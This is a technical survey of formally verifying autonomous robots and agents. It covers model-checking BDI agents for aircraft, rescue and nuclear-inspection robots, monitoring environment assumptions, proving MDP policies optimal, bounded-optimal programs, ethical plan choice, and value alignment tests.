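The satellite proofs do not cover everything the sensors could report. To keep the search manageable, Dennis and colleagues supplied only some of the possible positions and failures in each check. They also assumed that the agent reasons instantly, so new information could arrive only when it acted. The proofs therefore do not cover a thruster that breaks while the agent is reasoning. Dennis and colleagues list the inputs for each check, so readers can see these limits without studying the code.

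### Standing in for the pilot

The manufacturer of a crewed aircraft has to show that the aircraft is safe, but not that the pilot is. Webster, Fisher and colleagues explain in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that certification assumes a suitably qualified crew will fly it. An autonomous aircraft may have no human pilot, yet UK policy requires it to be at least as safe as a crewed one. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence about the software that replaces the pilot.

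Nobody can write down everything a good pilot does, so Webster and colleagues started with the UK's Rules of the Air, which all pilots are supposed to follow. They picked three rules, wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans that could taxi, take off, navigate, avoid other aircraft and land, and checked it with AJPF.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| If two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right | G(B approaching → B direction_right) |
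| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | G((B changing_heading ∧ B near_aerodrome ∧ ¬B told_otherwise) → ¬B direction_right) |
| Do not taxi without permission | G(B taxiing → B clearance_given) |

The agent satisfied all three formulas. The third requires the agent to believe that the aircraft has permission, so an aircraft that has heard nothing must stay where it is. "Changing heading" in the second formula covers only turns made for navigation, so the formula does not forbid a right turn to avoid a collision.

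The first two rules can still conflict, and Webster and colleagues used this to test the AJPF checker. They planted an error that stopped the agent from putting collision avoidance ahead of navigation. Near an aerodrome, the faulty agent would start turning right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the error when it checked the first rule.

A good pilot should sometimes break a rule. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right could cause a collision. Webster and colleagues gave the agent plans to turn left if it believes the other aircraft intends to turn left. Under the original formula for the first rule, this sensible decision would be an error, so they replaced it with separate formulas for an oncoming aircraft that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left, and one whose intention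 is unknown. The agent satisfied all of these formulas.

*Verifying autonomous systems* argues that such proofs can improve on the usual safety case, which can only assume that a pilot has good intentions. The argument is reasonable, but pilots must also show skill and judgement to earn a licence, and these three formulas test very little of that. The full Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and some rules depend on ideas such as likelihood and expectation that are hard to express in logic. Webster and colleagues present their proofs as one piece of evidence for certification, and say that the aircraft's other systems would need their own.

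The agent's beliefs may also not match the aircraft's movements. When another aircraft approaches, the agent's own plan adds the belief that the direction is "right". The proof shows that the agent made the correct decision and recorded it, but not that the aircraft turned.

### From "immediately" to "eventually"

The more recent *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) uses a much smaller agent. Its wheeled robot inspects a nuclear waste store. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives the robot, while a Gwendolen agent with a single plan watches for obstacles. If the agent believes the robot is too close to something, it orders a stop and records the belief "stopped".

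The original requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. AJPF cannot express deadlines, so Benjumea and colleagues checked

G(B too_close → F B stopped),

A robot would satisfy the formula "whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped" even if it stopped an hour after hitting a drum of waste. A robot with failed brakes would also satisfy it, because the agent records "stopped" as soon as it has given the order.

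A formula of this kind also holds automatically if its condition never arises. Benjumea and colleagues' printed code for the simulated sensors supplies "stopped" at random, but not "too close". Unless the full version supplies "too close", AJPF would verify the formula even for an agent with no plans. Engineers can guard against this by also checking that the condition becomes true in at least one run.

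Benjumea and colleagues also proved separately that, after a stop order, a model of the program between the agent and the motors replaces every movement command with zero speed. In a laboratory, they moved obstacles into the path of a real robot, and it stopped every time. These tests are better evidence about stopping distance than the AJPF proof is. They add that stopping is not always safe, because the robot might stop beside something hazardous.

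Other tools can check the deadlines. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) describes earlier work on platoons, groups of vehicles that drive in a convoy. AJPF checked the vehicles' decisions, and Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, checked the real-time requirements.

A different tool, PRISM, calculates the probability that a requirement holds. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) presents a simpler kind of BDI agent called LISA. Software can automatically translate a LISA program and a description of its environment into a PRISM model. AJPF checks the running program, but PRISM checks only this model, so its result depends on the translation being correct.

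### Keeping the agent small

AJPF is slow, partly because it runs a real program, which has many more small steps than a model. Webster and colleagues first wrote a simpler version of their aircraft controller for SPIN, which checked each rule in milliseconds. AJPF took minutes or hours per rule for the Gwendolen agent. Another reason is the state explosion caused by inputs. An agent that reads ten yes-or-no inputs three times could receive more than a billion different sequences. AJPF has less to check when different sequences lead to the same state, but they don't always do so.

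Checking agents separately can reduce the time and the number of states needed for a proof. Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that when the search robot finds a person, the lifting robot eventually believes the person is free, provided that messages always arrive. Checking the two robots together explored 254 states and took 78 seconds. Separate checks that the searcher sends the message and that the lifter acts on it explored 52 and 28 states and took 25 seconds in total. A short logical argument then combines the two results.

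In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher's main advice is to keep the agent as small as possible. He says its rules stay fairly easy to understand as their number grows, but the proofs become much harder, and verifying very large agents is probably infeasible. He hopes that 1,000 or even 100 logical rules can do what might otherwise take 100,000. In his approach, separate modules do the planning, and the agent only chooses between the plans they offer.

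A small agent is easier to verify, but the proof then covers less of the decision. Suppose a route planner offers the rescue robot two routes and reports only their lengths. The agent picks the shorter one, which crosses a weak floor. Because the agent doesn't believe the route is dangerous, it still meets every requirement about its beliefs. The proof would be useful only if the planner also reported how safe each route is, and engineers had separate evidence that those reports were accurate.

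Learning new plans raises a similar problem. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) notes that programmers normally supply all of a BDI agent's plans before it runs. If the agent later learns a new plan, the old proof no longer applies to the whole program. Checking only the new plan is not enough, because it could clash with an existing one, as the satellite's plans did. Dennis and colleagues suggest that agents might check new plans against their safety requirements before using them, but leave this to future work.

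Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose another use for readable plans. A nuclear inspector could ask a robot why it cannot go to a certain place. The agent would try out the instruction without moving and report which safety rule stopped it. This would test only the cases the inspector thought to ask about, but would not require any knowledge of logic.

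Designers have begun to combine BDI agents with neural networks. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a drone swarm that searches for disaster victims. Its BDI component chooses plans using both symbolic reasoning and a neural network's evaluation. The design limits how many goals the component may hold and how far its beliefs may differ from the truth. But the component's plans no longer fully explain its choices, because the network also influences those choices.

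*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between symbolic and learned systems as a compromise, because symbolic systems are often easier to verify but learned ones usually scale better. It reports that combining the two has not yet solved the problem of reliability.

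## Linking an agent's beliefs to the real world

A proof about a BDI agent covers what the agent chooses given its beliefs. To conclude anything about the building it searches or the satellite it steers, engineers must add statements about its sensors, motors and surroundings. They then need evidence that those statements are true.

### From measurements to beliefs

The program that turned the satellites' fuel pressures into statements such as "thruster x is broken" is an abstraction layer. In the design that Dennis and colleagues used, it sits between the agent and the control system. It also reduces exact coordinates to "close to the middle position" and turns the agent's decisions back into instructions for thrusters and valves.

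The proof about the agent does not cover the choice of thresholds in this layer. If the layer reported a broken thruster only when the pressure reached zero, the agent would not learn of a slow leak until the fuel was gone. The proof that it responds correctly whenever it believes a thruster is broken would still be valid.

The model checker AJPF can try every combination of the statements that this layer produces. This is an over-approximation of the environment because it includes every input the world could produce and some it probably could not, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor might report even that. If the agent obeys a rule for every combination, it will also obey the rule in the real world, so the verification doesn't need a model of physical details such as rubble or orbits.

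They prefer random inputs to a detailed model of the world because the assumptions in such a model lie deep in its code, where users may never notice them. With random inputs, any further assumption has to be stated in the theorem itself.

### Proving that the robot finds the person

For the search robot, AJPF established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been on every square of its grid. Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

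- Correct sensors: at every moment, the robot believes it sees a person if and only if the person is on the same square.
- Correct movement: at every moment, the robot believes it is on a square if and only if it is on that square.
- A stationary person: the person is on some square of the grid, q, and never leaves it.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees a person. By the agent check, it believes at some moment that it is on q. Because its movement is correct, it really is on q, where the person is. Its sensors are also correct, so it believes it sees a person, which contradicts the supposition. The robot must therefore believe at some moment that it sees a person. Because its sensors are correct, the person is on its square, so the robot has found them. An automated theorem prover confirmed the argument for a 3 by 3 grid.

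The proof fails if the person can move. Suppose the robot finds nobody on the first square and goes on to the second. Meanwhile, the person crawls from the ninth square to the first. The robot visits the remaining squares, marks them all empty and leaves, even though its sensors and movement were correct throughout. The proof requires the robot and the person to be on q at the same moment, but the agent check establishes only that the robot visits each square at some moment.

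Assumptions are also easier to criticise when they are written down. One assumption is that the person is on the grid, so the theorem does not apply if the robot's map leaves out their room. The program also breaks the movement assumption as stated, because the robot records its new position just before it sets off. It would be enough to make the weaker assumption that the robot always reaches the square it has recorded before it next reads its sensor.

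### Two robots and a message

Assume-guarantee reasoning extends this method to several components. Engineers prove that each component keeps a guarantee as long as its assumptions hold. They then show that the other components or the environment make those assumptions true. The argument for the searching and lifting robots has three steps:

1. Whenever the searcher believes it has found a person, it eventually sends the lifter a message (checked with AJPF).
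2. Every message that the searcher sends eventually arrives (assumed).
3. Whenever the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes that the person is free (checked with AJPF).

Therefore, whenever the searcher believes it has found a person, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. This assumes that messages arrive, which neither robot's program can guarantee because rubble may block the radio. The conclusion is also only about what the lifter believes. In this version, the lifter concludes that the person is free because it has moved some rubble, so to guarantee that the person is actually free, we must also assume that moving the rubble was enough.

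Dennis's later paper *Verifying autonomous systems* applies the method to a rover with separate modules for choosing targets, planning routes and carrying out plans. Each module has a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees, and engineers can verify each contract with whichever tool suits the module. They then use logic to combine the contracts and prove results about the whole rover, for example that it heads for the charger when its battery is too low for any other route. The contract for the module that chooses targets covers every position, but AJPF checked it only for particular positions, so results that rely on it are verified only for those positions.

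### Monitoring the assumptions

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that engineers cannot confirm assumptions about an environment until they know which environment the system will run in. They propose checking the assumptions during operation with a runtime monitor, a program that checks a running system against a specification.

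Dennis's paper tests this idea on a cruise-control agent. The agent receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. That makes 16 combinations each time the car acts, and checking one property against all of them required 4,906 states and took 32 minutes. The researchers then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This reduced the check to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes.

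To see what happens when an assumption is false, they removed the agent's ability to override a driver who accelerates dangerously. The weakened program failed the full check but still passed the one that used the assumptions. When they ran it in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor correctly reported the violation. The paper does not settle what should happen next, but suggests logging the event, handing control to a person or switching to a fail-safe mode.

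A monitor can check only assumptions that someone has written down. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) notes that developers rarely document them fully, and describes a tool that infers them from a model of the system. The monitor must also be able to observe the relevant facts. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) gives the example of a robot that assumes an obstacle in a walkway will still be there at the next step. The robot can see the walkway, so its monitor can detect if the obstacle is gone. The search robot cannot see the person until it finds them, so it cannot detect that they have moved. No monitor can show that "every message eventually arrives" is false unless engineers add a deadline.

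### Alarms that come too late

Even a correct alarm takes time. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) calculates the longest delay for a monitor that checks the connections between a robot's software components:

delay ≤ δ + h + η.

Here δ is the time a change takes to appear in the records the monitor reads, h is the longest gap between checks, and η is the time needed to report the result. The monitor runs every five seconds, so h is slightly more than that. A robot moving at half a metre per second could travel 2.5 metres in five seconds. The monitor may miss a fault that disappears before the next check.

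In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how often an alarm could have helped simulated robot arms. They saved the state of each attempt every few steps, then restarted from the saved points to see which responses could still succeed. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of one controller's 66 failed attempts included a saved point from which the arm had at least an even chance of success if it simply continued. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, backs off and tries again, raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response had an even chance at any saved point, so a better-timed alarm would not have been enough without a better response.

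False alarms also interrupt attempts that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate that even a detector that caught every failure would be worth using to stop and restart the arm only if it interrupted fewer than about 2% to 3% of these attempts. Their calculation counts only time and restarts. Many more false alarms would be acceptable where a failure could injure someone.

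Prediction can provide an earlier warning. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a model of the system to check whether every possible continuation would break a requirement. In its example, a rover inspects a simulated nuclear store and has to turn back if it detects high radiation. When the rover detects high radiation, the monitor immediately reports that the inspection cannot be completed, before the rover abandons the mission. This works only while the rover behaves as the model allows, so the monitor would not predict a broken wheel or a faulty radiation sensor.

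In slides also titled *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher criticises the popular practice of letting a system act freely and relying on a monitor to flag bad behaviour. He recommends proving properties of the agent, simulating or testing the control system, and running practical tests on the whole machine.

### Three answers about one handover

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, checked the results of proof, simulation and physical tests against one another. Their robot, BERT 2, picks up a table leg and hands it to a person. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed. The table shows the estimated success rates.

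| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking with PRISM | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 runs | 87.8% of 500 runs |
| Tests with 10 volunteers | 88% of 100 tests | no change |

The first PRISM model left out the possibility that the robot would drop the leg. The simulated robot dropped it too often, because the simulator used placeholder values for physical properties such as weight. In the volunteer tests, the robot dropped the leg twice and failed to detect a gentle pull seven times. Three times, the robot's motion tracking briefly lost the leg, so the robot did not detect that the person's hand was on the leg.

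Putting the measured sensor errors into the PRISM model barely changed its answer. The model let the sensors take new readings until they all agreed, so an error only caused a short delay. But the researchers had measured errors per handover, and in the laboratory an error usually ruined the whole attempt. They therefore limited each sensor to one reading per handover. They also added dropped legs and a software crash that had appeared once in the 500 simulations. The chance of success became

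0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 88.0%.

The original model had wrongly shown that the robot met the 95% requirement.

The researchers used the volunteer tests to adjust both the simulator and the PRISM model, so the final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if all 100 tests were independent, the true rate could be anywhere between about 80% and 93%. The errors that the comparison exposed are better evidence for the approach.

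One remaining disagreement between the simulations and the tests with volunteers came from treating the robot's belief that the person was ready as a fact. The robot was supposed to hand over the leg whenever the person was ready. It did so in all 446 relevant simulations, but in only 88 of 98 tests with volunteers. The simulation's checking program counted the person as ready only when the sensors reported it, so it could not detect failures caused by wrong sensor readings.

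### Safe-ROS

Benjumea and colleagues used different methods for different parts of Safe-ROS (2025), the nuclear inspection robot whose agent orders a stop near obstacles. The agent acts as a separate safety system, like those the nuclear and chemical industries already use to watch for a particular hazard and bring the plant to a safe state. The navigation software that normally drives the robot can make mistakes because of sensor noise or errors in estimating the robot's position, but nobody has to prove it correct if the safety system can always stop the robot in time.

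The table follows a stop from the obstacle to the wheels.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A laser scanner measures the distance to the obstacle | tests only |
| The abstraction layer turns a reading below 5 cm into the belief "too close" | tests only |
| The agent responds to that belief by ordering a stop | AJPF check, with no deadline |
| The order reaches the program that passes commands to the motors | tests only |
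| That program replaces movement commands with zero speed | proof about a model of the program |
| The robot stops before hitting the obstacle | tests only |

In simulation, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety system stopped it so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe areas. The safety system still had to intervene several times. In the laboratory, the robot stopped for every obstacle.

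Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not account for perception errors, delayed messages or unreliable motors. The navigation software and the safety system also share a scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both. The researchers intend to give each system its own hardware eventually.

The model of the motor-control program also differs from the real one, which the paper describes as letting the robot move again once stop orders cease. In the model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, so the proof does not cover an interruption in stop orders.

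They accept that a simple hardware switch could do this agent's job. The design would be more useful for responses that a switch cannot provide, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

### When a neural network supplies the beliefs

A laser scanner measures distance directly, but recognising a person in a camera image usually takes a neural network, which makes it much harder to justify assuming that the sensors are correct. Nobody can define exactly which images show a person, so engineers have no full specification to verify the network against, although they can prove narrower facts about its outputs.

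One approach is to prove that the system is safe as long as the network's error stays within a limit. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that engineers then need a bound on the error but no model of the camera. Suppose a robot must stay at least 30 cm from a wall, and its controller keeps the estimated distance above 50 cm. The robot is safe if the estimate is never more than 20 cm too high. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a similar idea, a "perception contract". This is a set that includes every output the network can produce, chosen so that the whole system is safe for any output in the set.

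The evidence for such a limit usually comes from test images. Conformal prediction uses the errors on those images to calculate a limit that new errors have a chosen probability of staying within. The calculation assumes that the new images come from similar conditions, and smoke or dust could make that false.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead starts with the rest of the system and calculates the least it needs from the network to stay safe. A monitor then checks whether the network's outputs meet that requirement. Because the monitor has no access to the true situation, it must treat any sequence of outputs that does not guarantee safety as an error, which can cause false alarms.

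For the search robot, a network that mistakes a coat for a person would end the search early. If the network missed one person in 50, the robot could stand on the person's square, mark it empty and eventually leave. It would still satisfy every property that AJPF proved about its beliefs, but its chance of finding the person would be at most 98%. Searching every square twice would raise that limit to 99.96% if the two errors were independent. But a network that misses someone covered in dust will probably miss them again, so the real improvement could be much smaller. The first PRISM model of BERT 2 also wrongly treated errors in repeated sensor readings as independent.

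## Proving that a decision is the best available

An agent can have accurate beliefs, avoid every plan it believes is dangerous, and still choose badly. A rescue robot that spends an hour on a search that could safely take ten minutes breaks no rule about its beliefs. Engineers may therefore want to prove that the agent's decision is the best available, which could mean any of four things:

- The agent avoids options that it believes are bad, which the model checker AJPF can establish for a BDI agent.
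- Its choice is optimal in a given model of the world.
- Its program is the best that its hardware can run.
- Its objective is the right one.

Each claim needs its own evidence.

### Optimal choices in a model

To call a choice optimal, engineers need a way to compare choices, and a Markov decision process provides one. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy in a state is the average total discounted reward from following the policy from that state onward.

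Suppose a robot's battery is charged, low or flat, and at each step the robot either searches or recharges. Every search earns 19 points. Searching with a charged battery leaves it low. Searching with a low battery has a 50% chance of leaving it low and a 50% chance of leaving it flat, which strands the robot for good. Recharging earns nothing and leaves the battery charged. Let γ be 0.9.

The best achievable values, V*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

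V*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s, a) V*(s′)],

where Σ adds up the terms for every possible next state s′. In words, a state is worth the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the state that follows. Here the solution is 100 for a charged battery, 90 for a low one and 0 for a flat one. The table shows what each action is worth.

| Battery | Search | Recharge |
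|---|---|---|
| charged | 19 + 0.9 × 90 = 100 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| low | 19 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0) = 59.5 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| flat | 0 | 0 |

The larger number in each row equals the value of the state, so the equation holds. The best policy is to search when the battery is charged and recharge when it is low.

### Checking a policy without listing the others

Anyone can check that this policy is optimal without evaluating any other. The policy and its three values form a certificate, and the checker needs to confirm two facts about it.

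No action is worth more than the value listed for its state, so no policy can beat the listed values. Taking one step under any policy and then collecting the listed value of the next state yields at most the listed value of the current state. The same is true of each later step. After n steps, the listed value still included in the total is multiplied by γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so in the long run only real rewards are left.

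Second, the policy's own action in each state is worth exactly the listed value, so no policy can achieve a better total.

The checker tests one inequality for each pair of a state and an action. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are 80 inequalities to test, compared with 4²⁰ (about 10¹²) policies. The same 80 inequalities also cover policies that choose actions at random or depend on the past. Guestrin and colleagues describe a linear program that finds the values from these inequalities. Bugs in the solver don't have to invalidate the result, because the checker tests the solver's answer independently.

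### How much an approximate answer can lose

For larger problems, engineers often have only an estimate of the values, V̂. A greedy policy takes whichever action looks best one step ahead, assuming that V̂ is right. The Bellman error is the largest difference in any state between V̂ and the value that this one-step look-ahead gives. If the error is at most ε, three steps limit how much the greedy policy can lose:

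1. Let d be the largest gap between V̂ and V*. Using V̂ instead of V* in a look-ahead changes the result by at most γd, because the look-ahead multiplies the next state's value by γ. So d ≤ ε + γd, which gives d ≤ ε/(1 − γ).
2. The greedy policy takes the actions that produce the look-ahead values. By the same reasoning, its true value is also within ε/(1 − γ) of V̂.
3. Looking one step ahead shrinks both gaps by the factor γ. The best value and the greedy policy's value are therefore each within γε/(1 − γ) of the look-ahead value, and so at most 2γε/(1 − γ) from each other.

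With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 × 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.18. If every reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 10, so the loss is at most 1.8% of that maximum.

In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee prove the same formula with ε as the largest error in the estimated values. Computing that error requires knowing the best values, whereas computing the Bellman error requires only the model and the estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". In its example, with γ = 0.99, a value error of 1% allows a loss of up to 198%. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the bound to objectives that use a measure of risk instead of the average outcome.

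Singh and Yee warn that a policy with a small loss can still fail at its task. Suppose the rescue robot earns 1 point for reaching a survivor and nothing for anything else. If the survivor is 17 moves away, that point is worth only 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17, at the start. A policy that never reaches the survivor therefore loses about 0.17, which is within the guaranteed limit of 0.18.

### Wrong models and very large ones

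The certificate applies only to the model. Suppose the engineers had set the chance of a low battery going flat at 5% when it was really 50%. The optimal policy in that model is to search all the time, and a valid certificate would give it a value of 137 from a full charge. In reality, that policy would be worth about 50, half of what the cautious policy earns.

Engineers can allow for errors in the model if they know how large those errors might be. Singh and Yee show that errors of up to α in the rewards add 2α/(1 − γ) to the possible loss, which is 0.2 for α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Errors in the transition probabilities can add more. If the values range from 0 to 10 and the model assigns one percentage point of probability to the wrong next state, a look-ahead can be off by 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09. This has the same effect as a reward error of that size, so it can add as much as 1.8 to the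 possible loss. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (2024) derives similar bounds for problems whose costs have no upper limit, if the policies remain stable.

These bounds require a trustworthy estimate of the error, which is hard to get for events that the model leaves out, such as a collapsing floor. A Markov decision process also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. A robot that doesn't know where the survivor is would need a model in which each state is a set of probabilities that the robot assigns to the possible locations, and there are infinitely many such states.

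A correct model can also be too large to check one state at a time. In Guestrin and colleagues' main example, an administrator looks after a network of m computers and can reboot at most one per step. In a ring of four, a working computer has a 95% chance of staying up if the one before it is working, but 47.5% if that one has failed. The network has 2ᵐ states and m + 1 actions. Checking one inequality for each pair of state and action would mean about 45 trillion inequalities for 40 computers.

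They approximate the value of the network by a weighted sum of small functions, each depending on only a few computers. An inequality holds in every state if it holds in the state where it comes closest to failing. A program can find that state by dealing with one computer at a time. If the first computer appears only in terms that also involve the second, the program works out the worst condition of the first for each condition of the second, and then drops the first from the problem. For 40 computers in a line, this takes about 39 small steps per action, instead of a search through a trillion states.

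Guestrin and colleagues used the method on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. The resulting policy may not be optimal, but if their algorithm converges to one policy, the formula above gives an upper limit on its loss. They cannot guarantee in advance that this limit will be small. If most of the computers affect one another directly, the computation in each step grows exponentially with the number of computers.

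### The best program for the hardware

The Bellman equation ignores the time an agent takes to decide. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a chess program might always find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It would lose every tournament game by running out of time. Deep Blue played well because its programmers accepted an incomplete search.

Russell and Subramanian therefore compare programs instead of moves. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in a given set of environments:

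best program = argmax over l of V(l, M, E).

Here l ranges over the programs that machine M can run, and V is the average score across the environments E. A best program always exists, because only finitely many fit in the machine's memory. Finding it is much harder than showing that it exists, because a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^(2²⁶) possible programs. Russell and Subramanian do not try to identify the best one for chess.

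The problem can be solved for a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. In a simple version, the machine has three reading rules. Rule A takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it does, the machine uses the best answer it has.

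| Program | Average quality |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| B alone | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| C alone | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| A, then C | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| A, then B, then C | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

No sequence of these rules averages more than 0.25, so B alone is a bounded-optimal program even though C reads letters better. If the next letter always arrived after exactly 10 seconds, C alone would be best.

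Russell and Subramanian give algorithms that provably find the best sequence of rules without trying every order. In a simulation with 40 neural networks as rules, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, at six letters a minute. They also prove a version of this result for rules that a machine learns from examples. If each learned rule and the machine's estimate of its quality are both within 0.01 of the best possible rule and the true quality, respectively, the final program probably loses at most 0.03 (0.01 + 2 × 0.01).

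These proofs cover sequences of ready-made rules, which are a tiny fraction of the programs a computer can run. Russell and Subramanian suggest that strict bounded optimality may be too demanding to yield many general results. They propose a weaker standard, which a program meets if running it on a machine faster by some fixed factor would let it match the best program on hard enough problems.

### Choosing the least serious breach

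Designers cannot always assign a number to each outcome, but they may be able to rank harms so that the agent can choose when every available plan is harmful.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an agent for an unmanned aircraft. The agent normally uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the current one isn't working, a separate planner suggests new ones and labels each with the principles it might breach. To compare two plans, the agent ignores the breaches they share and prefers the plan whose worst remaining breach is less serious.

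In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. The numbers in the table show how serious each breach is, with 4 as the worst.

| Plan | Possible breaches |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to itself (1), hitting the runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | damage to itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | hitting a crewed aircraft (4) |

In one scenario, an oncoming aircraft keeps matching the agent's turns. Dennis and colleagues used the AJPF model checker to examine this case for every order in which the agent's plans might succeed or fail. They proved that whenever the agent's plan breaches a principle, the agent believes that every untried plan breaches one at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

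Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, report a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". They print four formulas and say that similar ones can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice. The four printed formulas do not count breaches, so an agent could satisfy them by choosing a plan with two breaches over a plan with only the more serious of the two.

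Those beliefs include the planner's labels, which could be wrong. In the early prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. The ranking also treats a one-in-a-million risk of hitting someone the same as a near certainty. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes work on a different robot, which tries to keep people away from a hole. In that work, the researchers used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to calculate the chance that someone falls in.

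### The house that would not evacuate

A program can follow its ethical rules perfectly even when the rules are wrong. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) therefore want engineers to validate the rules as well as verify the program. Their example is a smart home that they programmed.

Suppose an autonomous house follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. During a fire at night, people can see to leave only if the house turns on the lights. The designers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. Turning on the lights would give a total of +9, but the principle forbids it because the lights are a slightly bad means to a good end. The house therefore applies the principle correctly but fails to evacuate anyone.

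Some researchers hope to avoid such mistakes by asking the people affected to approve the rules. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating verified properties into everyday language for this purpose. Dennis and Fisher doubt that approval is enough, because many people would have missed the problem with the lights. Even the researchers who built the system could not agree how to fix it.

They also recommend checking scenarios where the right answer is clear, such as "if there is a fire, the house always tries to evacuate". For the aircraft, a similar check confirmed that it lands on a public road only if no empty field is available.

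*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) describes an automatic check that finds missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. The rules use statements that can be partly true, such as "the risk is high". The check would probably not have helped the house, whose rules were consistent.

### A driving test for values

If people can state their goals as a reward function, they can test whether a robot's goals match. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driving test, with a few questions that work for any robot. They call a robot's policy ε-value aligned if, in every state, it falls at most ε short of the best policy under the human's reward function, and alignment is exact when ε = 0.

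Their method assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. Suppose the features are the number of dry squares and the number of water squares on a robot's route. The human gives each dry square −1 and each water square −50. One route crosses six dry squares, and a shorter one crosses two dry squares and one water square. Ignoring discounting, the human prefers the dry route by −6 − (−52) = 46 points. A robot with weights d for dry squares and w for water shares this preference if

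6d − (2d + w) = 4d − w > 0.

A robot with weights of −1 and −10 scores −4 + 10 = 6 and passes. Its weights differ from the human's, but it makes the same choice. A robot with weights of −1 and −3 scores −1 and fails, because it would take the short cut through the water. A robot with zero for both also fails, because it has no reason to avoid the water.

The full test has one inequality for each combination of a state, a best action in that state and a worse action. Each inequality compares the total features that follow from the two actions, assuming the robot then behaves as the human would want. If the robot's weights satisfy every inequality, any policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human. Many of the inequalities are redundant. In one grid world with an island, two questions about which route the robot prefers were enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions.

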